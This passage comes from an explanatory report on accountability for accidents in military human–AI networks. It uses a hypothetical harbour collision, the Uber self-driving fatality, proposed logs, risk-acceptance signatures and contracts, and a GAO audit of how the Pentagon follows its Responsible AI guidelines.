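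Suppose instead that the label came from an ally's ship. The base's state would still answer for the patrol boat, because its navy sent the boat. Under the 2001 articles, a state that helps another is responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, so the ally probably wouldn't be responsible for an honest mistake. The base's state could therefore have to answer for a sensor error when the ally keeps that sensor's error rates secret. Allies that share tracks should agree beforehand on what each will disclose after an accident.

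*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under formally specified conditions. The result applies only to real networks that meet those conditions. It is more useful to designers for identifying conditions to avoid than for excusing an accident afterwards.

### Blame for the nearest person

When it is hard to say who was at fault, the supervisor is easily blamed. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that this happens because observers most easily notice the operator's failure to step in, and because the operator is often the easiest person to sue.

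The best-known example comes from civilian roads. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. Police concluded that the driver had been streaming a television programme, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But *What's my role?* (2024), which maps responsibility for the crash, adds that Uber had not monitored whether its safety drivers were paying attention and had underestimated how far people relax when automation usually works. Its staff were also under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.

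People can still be blamed for what a machine does when they no longer control it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible for crashes, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers a way to estimate how much an operator contributed to an outcome. If the operator always does what the alert system indicates, anyone who knows the indication can predict the outcome without knowing anything about the operator, so the model puts the operator's causal responsibility at zero. In the control-room fault that the paper analyses, following the system was also the best policy, because the system was more accurate than the operator. A supervisor who had a clear picture of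 a fisherman on deck but didn't look at it also contributed nothing, but the result shouldn't excuse that supervisor, who could have contributed.

A fairer test, used by accident investigators, is whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. The base could put ten other guards through the same 20 seconds in a simulator, with the drone over the fuel store and the same workload beforehand. The guards mustn't know what is coming, or they will look for the mistake. If eight of them also let the patrol boat go, the job was badly designed and punishing the supervisor would achieve very little. If only one did, the navy could fairly question the supervisor's conduct.

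Supervisors may also blame themselves. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that people in military teams with AI may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over having done something wrong or failed to prevent it. It can affect operators who had too little time, the wrong information, or a system that had always worked before. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adds that a constant flow of information can give people who direct swarms an illusion of control. A supervisor who felt in command of the whole harbour may later struggle to accept that the veto was never much of a safeguard.

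### Reviews, signatures, logs and contracts

Several arrangements, some in force and some only proposed, try to settle who answers before anything goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who has to answer | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | The state that adopts the weapon | Mostly its own lawyers and ministers |
| A named official accepts the risk | That official | Superiors and any later inquiry |
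| Logs of what each agent knew and did | Everyone whose decisions or products they record | Investigators, and courts that can obtain them |
| Incident reports | The unit and its suppliers | A safety office, and legislators if they get copies |
| Independent audit | The department | The legislature, and the public if the audit is published |
| Contract terms | The supplier | The buyer |

The fisherman's family would get answers from these arrangements only if a court obtained the logs or somebody published an audit.

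*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the law of war requires a legal review of each new weapon, means or method of warfare before its use. States don't have to publish the results. Like the Pentagon's senior review, the legal review might not cover an unarmed patrol boat, and lawyers could disagree about whether the central module counts as a "means" of warfare.

A named official who accepts the risk would be more useful here. US military safety practice already requires this for hazards in new equipment, and it requires more senior officials to accept greater risks. For the base, the official would sign a statement that the camera mislabels about 6 boats in 20 in fog, that the network may send patrol boats on that label, and that the remaining danger of collision is acceptable. Much of the value of requiring a signature is that many officials would refuse to give it. The signature should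 lapse when the software changes or the official moves to another job, because otherwise no one in the post may have accepted the risk of the system as it now runs.

Logs matter most in a network, because memory and paperwork can't reconstruct decisions that several machines made within seconds. Haklidir would record every handover, including which machine passed what authority to which other machine, when, and in what circumstances. The base would also need the image that the camera labelled, the confidence figure, the software versions, the other assignments the module considered, and what was on the supervisor's screen. Since the camera sends imagery only on request, it would have to store the images itself. The choice of what to record can shift the blame, because a log that shows every button the supervisor pressed but not the picture the camera misread will make the supervisor look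 like the cause.

Reports of near misses could have prevented the collision. The camera had presumably mislabelled boats on earlier foggy nights, but the supervisor noticed or the patrol boat passed at a safe distance. People rarely report mistakes that could get them fired. To encourage reporting in US civil aviation, NASA collects pilots' reports and removes their names, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. An armed force that wants to learn from near misses has to punish less to get honest reports. That leniency seems justified for supervisors, but not for suppliers who know about a fault and don't report it.

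Auditors from outside the chain of command can ask whether any of this happens in practice, but they need access to secret programmes and to suppliers' models, and a legislature willing to act on what they find.

Contracts are the most direct way to bind suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main principles to become contract requirements. The ban on unapproved changes helps investigators, because a supplier couldn't secretly alter a model between the accident and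 their tests. It also shifts some responsibility to the government. If the camera's maker finds a dangerous fault and asks to switch the camera off, an official who refuses should answer for what happens next. The base would also need terms requiring suppliers to disclose error rates for each kind of weather, give notice of updates and hand over records after an accident.

### How well the Pentagon follows its guidelines

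The best recent evidence on compliance is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. The programme is based on six tenets from a 2021 memo. The tenets are guidance and are less binding than the directive on autonomous weapons. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo was "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

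GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025 and reports these answers:

- nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities;
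- four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets;
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said somebody would;
- six had identified operational risks and four had not.

The four projects with no identified risks may be more worrying than the six with some, though news coverage treated the six as the bad news. A target-recognition system or battlefield planning tool with no operational risks would be very unusual, so some of those offices may not have looked hard enough, although some projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring matter most for a network like the base's, because without monitoring nobody builds the record of errors in fog that a commander or an official accepting the risk would need.

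Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report, says an Air Force response described suppliers' proprietary models as lacking transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. It is hard for an official to accept a model's risks when the supplier won't describe them.

The central office had problems too. Its coordinating council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished by April. Officials from four parts of the department said that working together could have eased problems they had while the council wasn't meeting.

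GAO says its sample can't be generalised, so these findings don't show how common the failings are across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share between about 7 and 65 per cent. The offices supplied the answers themselves, before the January 2026 strategy made speed the priority. The survey also doesn't establish that any weapon skipped its legal review or its tests, which other rules govern.

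GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October. Pentagon officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being restructured.

NSPM-11's statement that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" applies only to the duties set out just before it, which forbid using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance and protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't address who answers for a wrong use of force or a collision in a harbour. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the accountability language strong but the means of enforcing it thin, since the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty for those obligations. A separate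 clause ordered a governance policy with reporting requirements within 90 days, which could partly fill that gap. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so the fisherman's family couldn't rely on it in court.
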